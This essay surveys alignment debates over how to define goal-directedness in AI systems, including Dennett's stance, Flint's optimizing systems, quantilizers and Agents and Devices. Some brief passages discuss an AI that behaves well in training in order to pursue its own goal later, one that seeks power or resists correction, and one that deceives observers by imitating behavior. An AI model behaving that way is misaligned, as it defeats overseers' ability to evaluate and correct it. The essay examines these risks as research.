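The physicist Max Tegmark similarly defined goal-oriented behavior in his book *Life 3.0* as "behavior more easily explained via its effects than via its cause". His example was a soccer player who scores the winning goal. Newton's laws most simply explain the ball's flight, but the player's desire for her team to score explains her behavior far more simply than a description of her atoms would.

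Definitions like these avoid the trouble with utility functions. An observer can still describe a falling stone as a maximizer, but the stone doesn't count as goal-directed because that description does not explain its fall any better than the mechanical one. The authors also thought that some experiments partly vindicated Dennett. They cited *Agents and Devices*, in which a program compares the two kinds of explanation for simple movements, and research on inferring goals from behavior.

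Other sources support the test less. Shah thought that knowing how a system works usually predicts more than knowing its goal, and gave OpenAI Five as an example. In a comment on a draft of the review, he said that an account based on explanation was a reasonable description of what people mean by goals but would not tell us much about AI risk.

Supporters of structural definitions have no reason to accept the test either. If a delivery robot is goal-directed because its software searches over routes, it remains so even when an engineer finds that software easy to predict. Most writers could accept the weaker half of the test, that a definition should provide some way to explain systems by their goals. But the authors took Dennett's side of the debate by also requiring that the advantage of such explanations grow with goal-directedness.

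The comparison with mechanistic explanations is also difficult to apply because the test refers to both the precision and the efficiency of predictions but doesn't specify how to weigh them against each other. If we have a chess program's code, we can predict every move exactly by running a copy of the program. An explanation by goals can never be more precise than that, so its only possible advantage is efficiency. The result of the test therefore depends on how much precision an observer is willing to give up to save effort.

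### Adapting to change

The authors found the broadest agreement on generalization. They reported finding no rebuttal to the claim that goal-directedness entails it, at least if the system is reasonably competent. A footnote explains that they meant the system will adapt to its environment in many cases, not that it will generalize perfectly.

The alignment sources support the claim in different ways. Shah based his informal definition on behavior in new circumstances, and Ngo's criteria include the flexibility to change plans when circumstances change. Wei Dai had listed unfamiliar situations as one reason a system that does well in training might later look incoherent. From this, the review inferred that a truly coherent system would cope with unfamiliar situations.

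*Risks from Learned Optimization* predicts that models that run their own search will generalize well, but warns that such a model may have learned a different goal from the one its designers intended. The model could then adapt skillfully to a new environment while pursuing the wrong goal. In this test, generalization means continuing to pursue the same goal, whether or not the designers intended it.

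The authors also looked outside alignment to psychology and neuroscience, where researchers have contrasted goal-directed behavior with habit for more than fifty years. In *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Dolan and Dayan (2013) call behavior goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of what the action leads to and the animal or person wants that outcome at the moment of choice. A habit comes from past rewards and continues regardless of the outcome's current value. It takes little computation but is inflexible.

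Two kinds of experiment distinguish goal-directed behavior from habits. In a devaluation experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then make the food unpalatable. They put the rat back with the lever but deliver no food, so it can't learn by pressing and tasting that the lever now leads to bad food. The rat's behavior is goal-directed if it presses less for the spoiled food than for food they left alone, and habitual if it presses as before.

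In the other experiment, the food starts to arrive just as often whether or not the rat presses. A rat that was pressing to get food now has no reason to continue, so it presses less.

An animal can pass a devaluation test early in training and fail it later, because extended practice turns goal-directed behavior into habit. Dolan and Dayan describe a study by Tricomi and colleagues that found the same in humans. Once a reward had lost its value, people with little training stopped favoring the action that earned it, while people with extensive training kept favoring it.

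Shah's TicTacToe programs show a similar contrast. The table of moves is like a habit, while the minimax program works out what each move will lead to. Spoiling the food, however, changes what the rat wants, whereas the third test is about changes in the environment. The experiment with free food is closer to that test because it changes what the lever does.

The agreement between the two fields is also less impressive than it seems. When a rat keeps pressing a lever for spoiled food, researchers classify the pressing as a habit, not as a goal-directed animal's failure to adapt. In this tradition goal-directed behavior is flexible by definition, so the experiments can't provide independent evidence that goal-directedness leads to flexibility. They do show that a large research community has long used the word this way, which is arguably all the review needed from them.

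That usage has lasted, even though researchers have questioned the theory around it. Dolan and Dayan already wrote that reflective and reflexive choice are probably two ends of a spectrum, and that newer experiments were challenging the core of the distinction. *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* also notes that some models of habit challenge the standard division into two systems. *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* still describes goal-directed control as allowing "flexible adaptation when goals or circumstances change". These challenges are to the idea that the brain has two separate systems, and they don't dispute the link between goals and flexibility.

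The third test therefore reflects a real consensus. But the sources don't settle how to measure generalization. Shah left this open, and so did the authors, who asked only for "a suitable definition" of generalization.

### How far ahead a system looks

The authors described a split most clearly for the fourth test. In neuroscience and in Dennett's philosophy, a system that looks only at immediate consequences still counts as goal-directed or intentional. In alignment writing, almost every source the authors considered connected goal-directedness with long-term consequences.

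Their three main examples were all from alignment. Ngo's criteria include sensitivity to effects over large distances and long periods. Shah's list of designs without goals includes agents that care only about what their human supervisor wants in the short term. Drexler distinguished his limited AI services from goal-directed systems partly because the services have the resources to consider only short-term consequences.

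Dolan and Dayan's survey supports the review's claim about neuroscience. A thirsty rat that presses a lever because it expects water a second later meets both of their criteria for goal-directed behavior. In the mathematical models they describe, habit and goal-directed choice are both ways of finding actions with good long-run results, but goal-directed choice searches through possible futures while habit relies on past experience. A longer timescale doesn't make a choice more goal-directed in these models.

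The authors suggested that alignment writers care about the long term because of the dangers they have in mind. One is the power-seeking that Shah described. Another is that an AI might behave well during training in order to pursue its own goal afterwards. Both involve planning for later outcomes. The authors also mentioned Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people optimize for it. They thought this would threaten humanity's existence only over long timescales and under enormous optimization pressure.

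The fourth test therefore treats far-sightedness as part of goal-directedness, though the review warned that this intuition doesn't necessarily apply to goal-directedness as people outside alignment understand it. That is a good reason to treat far-sightedness as a separate property that makes some goal-directed systems more dangerous. If it is part of the definition, the thirsty rat is only slightly goal-directed, however well it adapts.

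The wording also conflates two different properties. The discussion is about systems that consider the long-term consequences of their actions, but the test is about the timescale of their goals. A company might want to cure a disease within fifty years but plan only one quarter at a time, while a chess program may look twenty moves ahead to achieve a goal it reaches within hours. The review doesn't indicate which of them the test should rank higher.

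### Trying hard and losing

The fifth test divides competence into two parts. *Ideal accomplishment* is how far a system can get in achieving its goal, and *efficiency* is how fast or directly it moves toward the goal. In chess, ideal accomplishment is the ability to win, possibly against many different opponents, and efficiency includes how many moves the wins take. If two programs beat every opponent, but one needs 30 moves and the other 90, the first is more efficient even though their ideal accomplishment is equal.

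For systems that collect utility as they act, the authors used *regret* to distinguish ideal accomplishment from efficiency. Regret is the gap between the utility a system collects and the most it could have collected. Ideal accomplishment concerns how small the system could make this gap, while efficiency concerns how large the gap actually is.

The sources largely agree that ideal accomplishment matters little. Dennett holds that a weak chess player has the same sort of goal as a strong one but different beliefs about the position. A behavioral definition requires some minimal ability, since nobody can detect the goal of a system that fails completely, but a structural definition doesn't, because someone can look for the goal inside the system. Neither Ngo's criteria nor *Risks from Learned Optimization* requires success. Xuan's paper provides some experimental support, since its method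 recovers the goals of people and programs from attempts that involve mistakes, backtracking and failure.

Shimi had already argued for this half of the test in *Focus*, wanting a measure of how hard a system tries that doesn't depend on the result. AlphaGo wins against nearly everyone but consistently loses to AlphaZero, a stronger program. It would be odd to conclude from those losses that AlphaGo has stopped trying to win, as a definition based on success would suggest.

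He proposed comparing the system with what training toward the goal could have produced. Take a system with policy π and a goal G, which is a set of states of the world:

1. Give a reward of 1 for every state in G and 0 for every other state.
2. Collect all the policies that reinforcement learning could produce with this reward, including the poor ones that result from little training. Call this set Pol(G).
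3. Choose a way to measure the distance *d* between two policies. If they always choose a definite action, one can count the states in which they choose differently.
4. The focus of the system toward G is inversely proportional to its distance from the set.

If we measure that distance to the nearest policy in the set, then

focus(π, G) ∝ 1 / min over π′ in Pol(G) of *d*(π, π′).

A system that differs from the nearest trained policy in 5 states has four times the focus of one that differs in 20. If the system's policy matches one of the trained policies, the distance is zero and its focus is as high as possible. A beginner at Go can therefore be fully focused on winning, if some early stage of training would produce the same play.

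Including poorly trained policies also creates the main problem. Training can start from any policy, and with no training the result is that same policy. If zero training counts, every policy is in the set and is fully focused on every goal. *Focus* suggests requiring a minimum amount of training, perhaps enough to update the value of every state at least once.

Commenters argued that this condition could be too strict or too lenient. Collman pointed out that a program that had visited every state in Go would be extremely capable, which makes competence part of the test again. If the program estimates values with a general formula, one update can change the estimates for all states, so the condition demands almost nothing. Shah imagined someone who wants to eat sweet things and tries an unfamiliar fruit, which turns out to be bitter. A policy trained on every state would avoid the fruit,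 so the person's reasonable experiment would count against their focus on sweet things. Shimi accepted that the example showed a real limit, although he thought the person could still score well if such mistakes were rare. He later wrote that the condition no longer convinced him and that he had no decent replacement.

Shah's second objection was about generalization. The simplest learning algorithms keep a separate value for each action in each state, so what they learn in one state doesn't carry over to others. Measuring focus against their policies would leave out generalization, which Shah considered a key feature of goal-directedness. Allowing every possible algorithm wouldn't help, because any policy could then be included by writing an algorithm that outputs it when the goal is G and learns normally otherwise. Shimi began to doubt that reinforcement learning was the right tool, but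 he still believed focus could be measured somehow.

The measure also has trouble identifying the goal. If G contains every possible state, every policy is optimal, so any system counts as fully focused on a goal that excludes nothing. Shimi wanted to give such trivial goals less weight but had no exact formula. Collman raised a less extreme case, a system that fetches him bananas. He didn't want to call it fully focused on the goal "fetch me bananas or beat me at chess". He suggested testing the system in many environments, including one with no bananas and a chess position where it could checkmate in one move. Shimi doubted this solved the problem, because he thought focus toward a larger set of states could never be lower than focus toward a smaller set inside it. That seems wrong. If the checkmate is one move away and the bananas are in another room, training on the combined goal may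 well teach a system to play the move. A system that fetches the bananas instead would then be some distance from the trained policies.

Michele Campolo, another member of the group, found two goals that the measure barely distinguishes. In his example, there are 100 states in a row, and in each state a system can step forward or return to the start. One system learns to reach state 50 and another state 51. They behave differently only in state 50, where the first returns to the start and the second steps forward. With a longer row the difference becomes as small as you like, so each system is almost perfectly focused on the other's goal. Shimi answered that perhaps nobody can distinguish these goals by behavior.

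These objections don't affect the AlphaGo example, which only has to show that losing is compatible with trying, but they do show how hard it is to turn that observation into a number. The review mentions focus in a footnote to its claim about ideal accomplishment and doesn't use the formula. It was right to leave the formula out, both because of the technical problems and because a barely trained policy may take a slow, roundabout route to its goal and still count as fully focused, which fits badly with the other half of the fifth test.

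### Efficiency and the case of quantilizers

The claim that efficiency should rise with goal-directedness has narrower support, which the authors found mainly in behavioral definitions. The intentional stance assumes that a system acts rationally, so a system it predicts well should pursue its goal as efficiently as its beliefs allow. Tegmark's definition and Ronny's proposal share this assumption. Structural definitions don't explicitly require efficiency, but the authors thought they "hint" at the link because they rely on processes, such as search, that approximate rational choice. This inference makes the agreement among definitions look wider than it is.

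The test also leaves out a system's beliefs, which is an important omission. A hiker with an outdated map may take a long detour around a bridge that she believes is closed. Dennett would predict her route from her beliefs and her wish to get home, and her detour is rational. But the test measures how fast a system accomplishes its goal, so it would rank her as less goal-directed than a hiker with a better map. The authors had attributed the weak chess player's losses to poor beliefs, and they could have treated the hiker's delay in the same way.

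They did discuss one possible counterexample, the *quantilizer*. Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed quantilizers as a safer alternative to maximizers. The abstract, given in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), describes a maximizer told to make money on the stock market. The maximizer doesn't take into account whether it causes a crash, because its utility function measures only the money.

A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution*, which gives each possible action a probability. One might base it on what human traders do. The quantilizer ranks the actions by utility, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one at random. Apart from ties and rounding at the cutoff,

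Q(*a*) = γ(*a*) / *q* if *a* is in the top fraction, and 0 otherwise,

where γ(*a*) is the action's probability in the base distribution. No action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was before. With *q* = 1 the quantilizer just imitates the traders, and as *q* approaches 0 it turns into a maximizer that can choose only among actions the traders might take.

Suppose the traders are equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, and the most profitable plan would crash the market. The traders have a 0.1 percent chance of choosing that plan, while a maximizer is certain to choose it. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 most profitable plans, so it has a 1 percent chance of choosing the plan that crashes the market. On average, the quantilizer makes less money than the maximizer but more than the traders.

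In the review's terms, a quantilizer gives up some efficiency while trying to keep its ideal accomplishment. The authors reasoned that if it still achieves the goal in many cases, this weakens the link between efficiency and goal-directedness. Efficiency might affect how dangerous goal-directed systems are without being part of what makes them goal-directed.

But their conclusion doesn't follow from the fact that the quantilizer still achieves its goal. Achieving the goal is a matter of ideal accomplishment, which according to the first half of their test has no bearing on goal-directedness beyond a minimum. The quantilizer would be a counterexample only if it were just as goal-directed as the maximizer while being less efficient, and they gave no argument that it is. Anyone who accepts the test can reply that a quantilizer is less goal-directed, which is roughly what one would expect of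 a design for limited optimization.

The authors kept the efficiency requirement without answering the objection they had raised. The fifth test therefore combines a fairly widely accepted idea, that a system can pursue a goal and be bad at it, with an assumption that comes mostly from Dennett's side.

It is also unclear how much a quantilizer can achieve without the dangers of a maximizer. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a later forum post, considers quantilizers that draw their base distribution from a generative model, which produces samples resembling its training data. It argues that such a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. Likewise, in the trading example, lowering *q* from 0.1 to 0.01 leaves only the best ten plans, which raises the average profit but also increases the chance of a crash from 1 percent to 10 percent.

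## The unsettled choice between behavioral and structural definitions

In a June 2020 post, seven months before the 2021 review, Shimi argued that goal-directedness is behavioral rather than structural, meaning that it depends on what a system does and not on how it works inside. By "behavior" he meant everything the system would do in every possible environment. If two systems always behave the same way, he wrote, they are equally goal-directed, even if one contains a huge lookup table and the other a little person making the decisions.

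Few pairs of systems meet that condition. Shah's two TicTacToe programs don't, because they play differently when the rules change, so Shimi could call one goal-directed and the other not.

Shimi started from what people wanted the concept for. Shah had asked whether AI systems must be goal-directed to be competitive, and whether less goal-directed ones would be safer. Safety and competitiveness depend only on what a system does. Shimi reasoned that goal-directedness should too, because otherwise two equally safe and competitive systems could differ in goal-directedness, and the concept would not predict safety or competitiveness. He acknowledged that this assumes different levels of goal-directedness always bring different levels of safety or competitiveness.

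He still thought structure was useful, because nobody can observe a system's complete behavior and its source code is often all a researcher has. He planned to define goal-directedness by behavior and then use the code to work out how goal-directed a system is.

### Anger, AlphaGo and causes

Ngo called this a bad argument, because goal-directedness is only one of the things that affect safety. He compared goal-directedness to anger. Two equally angry people may not be equally dangerous, since one may be tired and go to sleep instead of starting a fight. He also expected a behavioral definition of anger to miss important facts, for example that angry people fantasize about punching others, or that someone can pretend to be angry.

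Shimi agreed that his argument probably failed but kept its conclusion. He replied that if a person would act exactly the same whether truly angry or pretending, the difference doesn't matter to someone who wants to know whether that person will throw a punch.

The two had also meant different things by "internal structure". Shimi meant source code or the physical state of a brain, while Ngo meant a more abstract description of how a system thinks. Ngo's example was AlphaGo, which searches through possible games and picks moves that do well in many of them. One of its neural networks plays Go very well even without that search. It would be hard to tell the full system from the lone network by watching them play, but knowing which is which helps predict their moves in positions nobody has seen them face. Ngo therefore regarded cognitive and behavioral descriptions as describing the same pattern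 at different levels of abstraction. He didn't see why the cognitive description was less legitimate, or why anyone needed to search for a definition.

Ngo also dismissed the case of two generally intelligent systems that behave identically but think differently. An infinite lookup table could create such a case in theory, but he thought these cases too remote to shape everyday concepts. He compared Shimi to someone who tells a rocket builder that her concept of length is inadequate because it breaks down at the speed of light. His argument is a good reason to stop worrying about lookup tables, but it doesn't favor structural definitions. If any two advanced systems we could build that behave identically also think alike, then judging them by their complete behavior never gives the wrong answer.

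Another commenter pointed out that although danger may depend only on behavior, goal-directedness could be one of the causes of that behavior, and a cause need not be defined by its effects. Whether a driver endangers others depends only on how they drive, but that doesn't make drunkenness a way of driving. Shimi accepted this objection too, and it seems to refute his original argument. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a family of accounts in which a goal is also a cause, producing the behavior that people associate with having it. On those accounts, detecting goal-directedness means probing a system for objectives that nobody specified.

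Another objection was that an observer can assign any goal to a system based on its behavior alone, unless the observer makes a strong assumption about the system. Shimi thought he could avoid this problem. By the end of the discussion, he still favored a behavioral definition but admitted that he had no conclusive argument for one. He wrote that the best he could do was to try it and see whether he failed.

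### Search, selection and control

The 2021 review also discusses whether "optimization" could replace "goal-directedness". The same division appears there, because the review uses two definitions of optimization, one structural and one behavioral.

The structural definition is *internal search*, which means searching a set of possibilities for the best option according to some objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization* has a strict version, in which a system is an optimizer only if it searches for outputs, plans or the like that score high on an objective explicitly represented within it. A chess program that uses minimax qualifies, but a bottle cap doesn't because it runs no search, even though it reliably keeps water in the bottle.

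In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski argued that this definition covers only half of what people call optimization. In *selection*, a process can try many options, get feedback on each and try again, and only its final choice matters. In *control*, a system gets a single path through the world, and every decision along the way matters. Demski's main example of control was a heat-seeking missile, which may track its target with a simple model of the world and steer by fixed formulas, without comparing alternatives. Under the strict definition, the missile would then have no goal, even though it explicitly calculates how to hit its target.

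A chess program is a controller because its moves in a real game are final, but it chooses each move by selecting among many imagined continuations. Demski thought systems start to seem like agents somewhere before they combine control and selection in this way. He also considered whether selection and control might be two ways to analyze a system instead of two kinds of system, and finished the post "still somewhat confused".

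One commenter argued that search is not a sign of sophistication. To heat a hot tub from 60 to 102 degrees Fahrenheit, you leave the heater on while the water is too cold, and switching it on and off won't heat the water any faster. People search when they don't yet know the best thing to do. If that is right, a system that doesn't search may have an easy or well-understood task.

A co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization* explained in the comments why the paper focused on search. Given a very different input, a system that searches will still pick an output that scores well on its objective, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working. The co-author had fairly low confidence in this. They would have liked a purely behavioral distinction, because behavior is what causes harm, but they and their co-authors had been unable to find one. So even this structural definition was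 partly a substitute for a behavioral property, the ability to keep pursuing an objective in new circumstances.

### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines optimization by behavior. An *optimizing system* tends to move from any configuration in a large set, the *basin of attraction*, into a much smaller *target set*, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system includes both the thing that changes and whatever changes it. A team of builders with their materials and site is an optimizing system, because if someone removes a wall overnight, the builders put it back. Billiard balls bouncing around a table are not an optimizing system, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest.

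Flint's computational example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by *gradient descent*, which means repeatedly taking a small step downhill. The program minimizes

f(*x*) = (*x*² − 2)²,

whose slope is 4*x*(*x*² − 2), and each step subtracts 0.001 times the slope from the current estimate. From an estimate of 1, the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004, and the estimates keep rising toward 1.414. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84, the next estimate is 2.916, and the program works its way back down.

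Flint wrote that the first guess can be any number, which is not quite true. If the guess is 0, the program stops there because the slope is zero, and a guess of −1 leads to −1.414. These exceptions don't contradict the definition, because Flint allows every basin to have limits.

The definition also covers a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, even though the ball has no goal. Flint treated optimization as a matter of degree. A robot programmed to move the ball to the bottom can lift it over a barrier, so the ball and robot together withstand more kinds of disturbance than the ball alone. A tiny change to the robot's memory could also make it take the ball somewhere else, and Flint suggested that this might point toward something like agency.

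### Four cases that don't line up

The hope in the review was that goal-directedness would equal one of these kinds of optimization, or that one would at least contain the other. The review's examples show why this hope failed. In the chess example, the player could be a program that looks only two moves ahead and usually loses.

| Case | Internal search? | Optimizing system? | Goal-directed? |
|---|---|---|---|
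| Thermostat | No | Yes, with the room it heats | Yes for Dennett, no if search is required |
| Growing tree | No | Yes | Hardly, by the five tests |
| Gradient descent finding √2 | Yes | Yes | Hardly, by the five tests |
| Weak chess program | Yes | Not against strong opponents | Yes for Dennett, and plausibly on structural definitions |

Dennett counted the thermostat as an intentional system, though one with a very abstract goal, because the same device could regulate the water level in a bathtub or the speed of a car. Flint's example is a tree, which keeps growing toward its full size after someone cuts off a branch and can sprout a new trunk if cut at the base. No part of the tree compares alternatives.

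The tree and the square root program show that an optimizing system need not be goal-directed. Flint had also claimed that all goal-directed agents are optimizing systems. The reviewers objected that an optimizing system has to succeed, while a goal-directed system may be bad at reaching its goal. The weak chess program supports their objection, but only against some opponents. It may reliably beat beginners, in which case the program and the beginner together are an optimizing system. Flint's definition describes a system along with its surroundings, whereas people who say that the program wants to win are describing the program, whoever it plays.

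Flint's definition is also vague about how small the target set must be. In a discussion of Demski's post, Shimi asked whether a system still counts if its target set includes all but one of its possible configurations.

Writers with structural definitions, such as Ngo, assume that goal-directed systems use internal search and then add further requirements. Those with behavioral definitions count some systems that don't search at all, such as thermostats, as goal-directed. The reviewers concluded that neither search nor goal-directedness could be treated as a subset of the other "without rejecting one half of the literature".

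The two sides disagree mostly about whether a goal-directed system must search. There is less dispute about whether searching is enough to make a system goal-directed. Ngo's further requirements imply that it is not, and a behavioral definition gives no reason to count every system that searches.

Even the relationship between the two definitions of optimization is disputed. Shimi thought that every system with internal search was also an optimizing system. A commenter replied that a system searching with a false model of the world may fail to optimize anything outside itself. Shimi answered that a search that converges at least brings the computer's own memory into a small set of states, as the square root program does. The commenter then described a program that finds a minimum by solving an equation directly instead of improving an initial guess, so it is hard to say what its basin of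 attraction would be.

The comparison therefore did not reconcile the definitions. The authors found that most writers agree that goal-directedness "isn't just optimization", but this agreement, like the first of the five tests, is only about what the concept is not. They could apply the tests to both behavioral and structural definitions, but the tests gave little help in choosing between the two, except that the test about explanation leaned toward Dennett.

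Shah wrote in his newsletter summary that people often understand goal-directedness as behavioral and optimization as mechanistic. Adopting that usage would settle the choice by giving each kind of definition its own term. Shimi replied that he didn't think the review had claimed this difference between the two concepts, since it presented both a behavioral and an internal version of each. Mark Xu later also distinguished behavioral from mechanistic accounts.

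### Agency

"Agency" was the other candidate to replace "goal-directedness". Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, drew on several fields to set three conditions for it:

- *Individuality*: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system actively changes how it interacts with its environment, and does not merely undergo the interaction.
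- *Normativity*: these changes can succeed or fail by some norm.

A person with an involuntary tremor isn't exercising agency, because the tremor doesn't succeed or fail by any norm of the person's own. But Barandiaran and colleagues found genuine agency even in minimal systems resembling early cells, which help to sustain themselves by regulating their exchanges with the environment. They excluded systems that only satisfy norms imposed from outside, such as an externally fixed function to optimize. That seems to exclude AlphaGo, which alignment writers treat as a standard example of a system with a goal, because its designers chose winning as its objective.

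Ngo, by contrast, used "agency" and "goal-directedness" for the same concept. The reviewers judged that the concepts overlap significantly but imperfectly, and kept "goal-directedness" because it seemed more tractable. They gave little argument for that, but the biological definition would have been a poor substitute. Its rule against outside norms could exclude an AI that pursues a goal its designers gave it, which is the kind of AI the Misspecified Goal argument is about.

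### Shimi's restatement in August 2021

Shimi returned to the original question in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* and called his writing from the previous year "confused and confusing". He worried that readers had taken him for a behaviorist, someone who thinks mental concepts are unnecessary. He pointed out that behaviorism wouldn't fit the intentional stance, his preferred approach, because Dennett ascribes beliefs and desires to systems based on their behavior and circumstances.

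Shimi's revised claim was more modest. He wrote that people who discuss goal-directedness care about a range of possible behaviors, such as seeking power or resisting correction, and need to understand that range better. Even someone who wants a structural definition needs this understanding, since the structure would have to make the system behave in certain ways. Shimi repeated that checking a real system would probably require knowledge of its internals. He had also come to see more value in asking what a system could justifiably believe, given its training data and learning algorithm.

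The restatement removes much of the conflict with Ngo because Shimi no longer insists that behavior supplies the whole definition. Shimi also said he would be wrong if nobody can formalize the range of goal-directed behaviors, in which case researchers should turn to other approaches, however useful a formalization would have been. He had seen no convincing argument that formalizing it was impossible.

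One commenter agreed strongly and suggested studying how brains produce goal-directed behavior, which Shimi admitted he had tended to neglect. Another commenter asked how a range of behaviors could identify a goal-directed system, since the system could deceive observers by temporarily imitating any behavior it was physically capable of. The same commenter offered several possible answers, including that some behaviors are much more likely than others, that limited computing power restricts how well a system can pretend, and that researchers might find structural signs that a system is not deceiving them.

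Shimi replied that a system must eventually behave in a goal-directed way to achieve its goal. He wasn't sure that anyone could detect deception by examining a system's internals. His reply defends a definition based on complete behavior, because that includes whatever the system does once it stops pretending. But it is much less help to someone who has to decide before that point whether to deploy the system.

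## How four definitions scored on the five tests

In their 2021 review, Shimi, Campolo and Collman assessed four definitions without first choosing between behavioral and structural ones. Ngo's definition is structural and the other three are behavioral. The table summarizes the reviewers' verdicts, which they gave in words, without points or pass marks.

| Definition | What goals are | Explainability | Generalization | Far-sightedness | Competence |
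|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett's intentional stance | Weak, because it doesn't say what a goal is | Strong | Good | Silent | Good |
| Best explained as maximizing a utility function | Good, if someone can measure simplicity | No separate verdict | No separate verdict | No separate verdict | No separate verdict |
| Ngo's six criteria | Promising but hard to evaluate | Satisfying | Good, assuming competence | Good, because one criterion requires it | Good |
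| Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence | A goal is a utility function plus a prior | Clear only for perfect systems | Good | Silent | Very good |

Three of the four definitions are closely related. The utility version is an attempt to make Dennett's intentional stance precise, and Kosoy told Ngo in a comment that her definition might also count as a formalization of it.

### Dennett's intentional stance

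Dennett's account did worst on the question of what goals are. He relies on the everyday idea of a desire, which the reviewers thought might be enough for explaining how people understand one another but not for a general theory of goals. Shah was more generous in his newsletter summary, pointing out that many functions are too complicated ever to be the better explanation of a system's behavior, so Dennett's account does exclude them as goals. That seems right, since the test only requires that goals not include every utility function.

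Dennett's account passes the explainability test by definition, since the test came largely from him. The reviewers admitted that his decent overall score might be partly because his book makes up so much of the literature.

On generalization, the reviewers relied on Dennett's claim that a system with rich enough senses will notice and adjust to changes in its surroundings. A simple thermostat can't tell whether it is controlling the temperature of a room or a bathtub, but a more perceptive system could. Dennett's account did well on competence because he assumes that the system is rational.

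The reviewers' main complaint about Dennett's account was that it is not formal. "Better explained" could refer to accuracy, computing effort or both, and Dennett doesn't say how many wrong predictions should rule out an explanation. This worried them because people ascribe minds so easily. Their example was ELIZA, an early computer program that played a psychologist by picking out keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. Its programmer, Joseph Weizenbaum, was surprised by how quickly people became attached to it. The reviewers also cited contrary evidence from an experiment in which participants slightly favored the design stance when explaining a humanoid robot's actions.

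ELIZA illustrates human error better than it illustrates a flaw in Dennett's account. A short list of rules predicts its replies exactly, so describing it as having beliefs and desires adds nothing. But a formal standard would help show when such descriptions add nothing in harder cases, where nobody has the rules.

### Fernandez's reply to Shah

Ronny Fernandez, posting as Ronny, answered Shah in 2019. He accepted that every system maximizes some utility function and asked when a system is worth modeling that way. His test case was Shah's twitching robot. One program could predict the robot by printing "twitch" over and over. Another could model the whole world, work out the consequences of every movement, and choose the movement that maximizes a utility function rewarding whatever the robot's twitching actually causes. The second program is longer and predicts no better, so the robot is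 not goal-directed.

Fernandez distinguished two ways the utility model might be more efficient. It might save time, as the intentional stance does for someone playing against a chess computer. Or it might compress the behavior, so that the shortest program that predicts the system models it as a maximizer.

The time saved depends on who is predicting. Compression depends on the programming language, but only up to a fixed number of bits, because one can always add a translator to the program. If translators between two languages take at most 2,000 bits, the shortest programs for the same system differ in length by at most 2,000 bits. That difference hardly matters for a very complicated system, but it could change the result for a simple one.

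Shah replied under *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* that the idea was close to one of his own and proved too much as an argument about AI risk. He said that many of his relatives have no better model of a laptop than that it is pursuing some goal, and asked whether they should worry about laptops taking over the world. A commenter answered that a definition should also count a mouse as having goals, though nobody thinks mice are dangerous. The commenter thought the danger grows with the amount of optimization power a system has under the best model of it.

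The laptop example is a problem only for the time-saving version. Under the compression version, Shah's relatives are wrong, because the shortest program that predicts a laptop doesn't depend on what they know.

Another commenter raised a practical difficulty. Suppose someone proposes a design for an advanced AI and we want to know whether it might deceive us. To apply the definition, we would have to work out how the system behaves and compare that with the behavior of many possible maximizers. By then we could probably answer the question about deception directly.

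The reviewers discussed only what this definition implies about goals. They judged that it avoids the problem with utility functions because it requires the explanation to be simpler than a mechanical one, but they left open how to measure simplicity. Shah's newsletter covered the remaining criteria in a single sentence, which said that the definition does well on all five. That is doubtful for far-sightedness, because a system that maximizes something over the next second may be as easy to explain by its utility function as one that plans for decades.

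### Agents and Devices

Shah's summary named an existing paper as an example of this approach. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation of probability. They left out the design stance and compared two classes of explanation:

- A *device* is a rule that goes directly from what the system has observed and done so far to the probabilities of its next action.
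- An *agent* is a utility function together with a policy that usually takes the best action for it and sometimes makes a mistake.

The calculation begins with a probability of 1/2 for each class. It averages over all the devices to find how probable they make the observed actions, and calls the result M_d. The corresponding average over agents is M_g. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | behavior) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

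If the agents together make the observed actions nine times as probable as the devices do, the system is an agent with probability 0.9.

In theory, the averages should favor simple explanations. Orseau and colleagues proposed giving a device whose shortest program is ℓ bits long a weight of 2^−ℓ, so that each extra bit halves the weight. But they noticed that if every computable rule counts as a device, some devices are programs that contain a planner and a goal. Such a device acts exactly like the agent, and its description is longer only by the length of the planner, so the device explanation can never score more than a fixed amount below the agent explanation.

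They proposed fixing this with a prior that also penalizes long computations, but that creates the opposite problem. The prior doesn't penalize the computation agents use for planning, so everything may start to look like an agent. To compensate, they suggested doubling the penalty on the length of the utility function, which would give a 10-bit utility function a weight of about one in a million instead of one in a thousand. They gave no principled reason for doubling the penalty rather than tripling it, and the choice could change the result in close cases.

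The experiments used a small grid with walls and four balloons, colored red, green, blue and magenta. The experimenters steered a yellow triangle around the grid, and the program classified the triangle as an agent or a device. A device could respond only to its last move and to what was in the cell ahead. There are 4 possible last moves and 6 kinds of cell, which makes 24 situations and about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. An agent could have one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon.

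| What the triangle did | Probability of device | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 0.92 | 0.08 |

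The zeros are rounded. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the probability that it was a device was about one in a thousand, and when it ran in circles, the probability that it was an agent was about four in a billion.

The 2021 review credited these results partly to an appropriate simplicity prior. But in the experiments, Orseau and colleagues gave the four goals equal weight and treated all possible responses in each situation as equally likely beforehand. The results fit intuition, but they don't test the simplicity prior that would be needed to rule out strange goals, because the experimenters had already excluded those by allowing only four goals.

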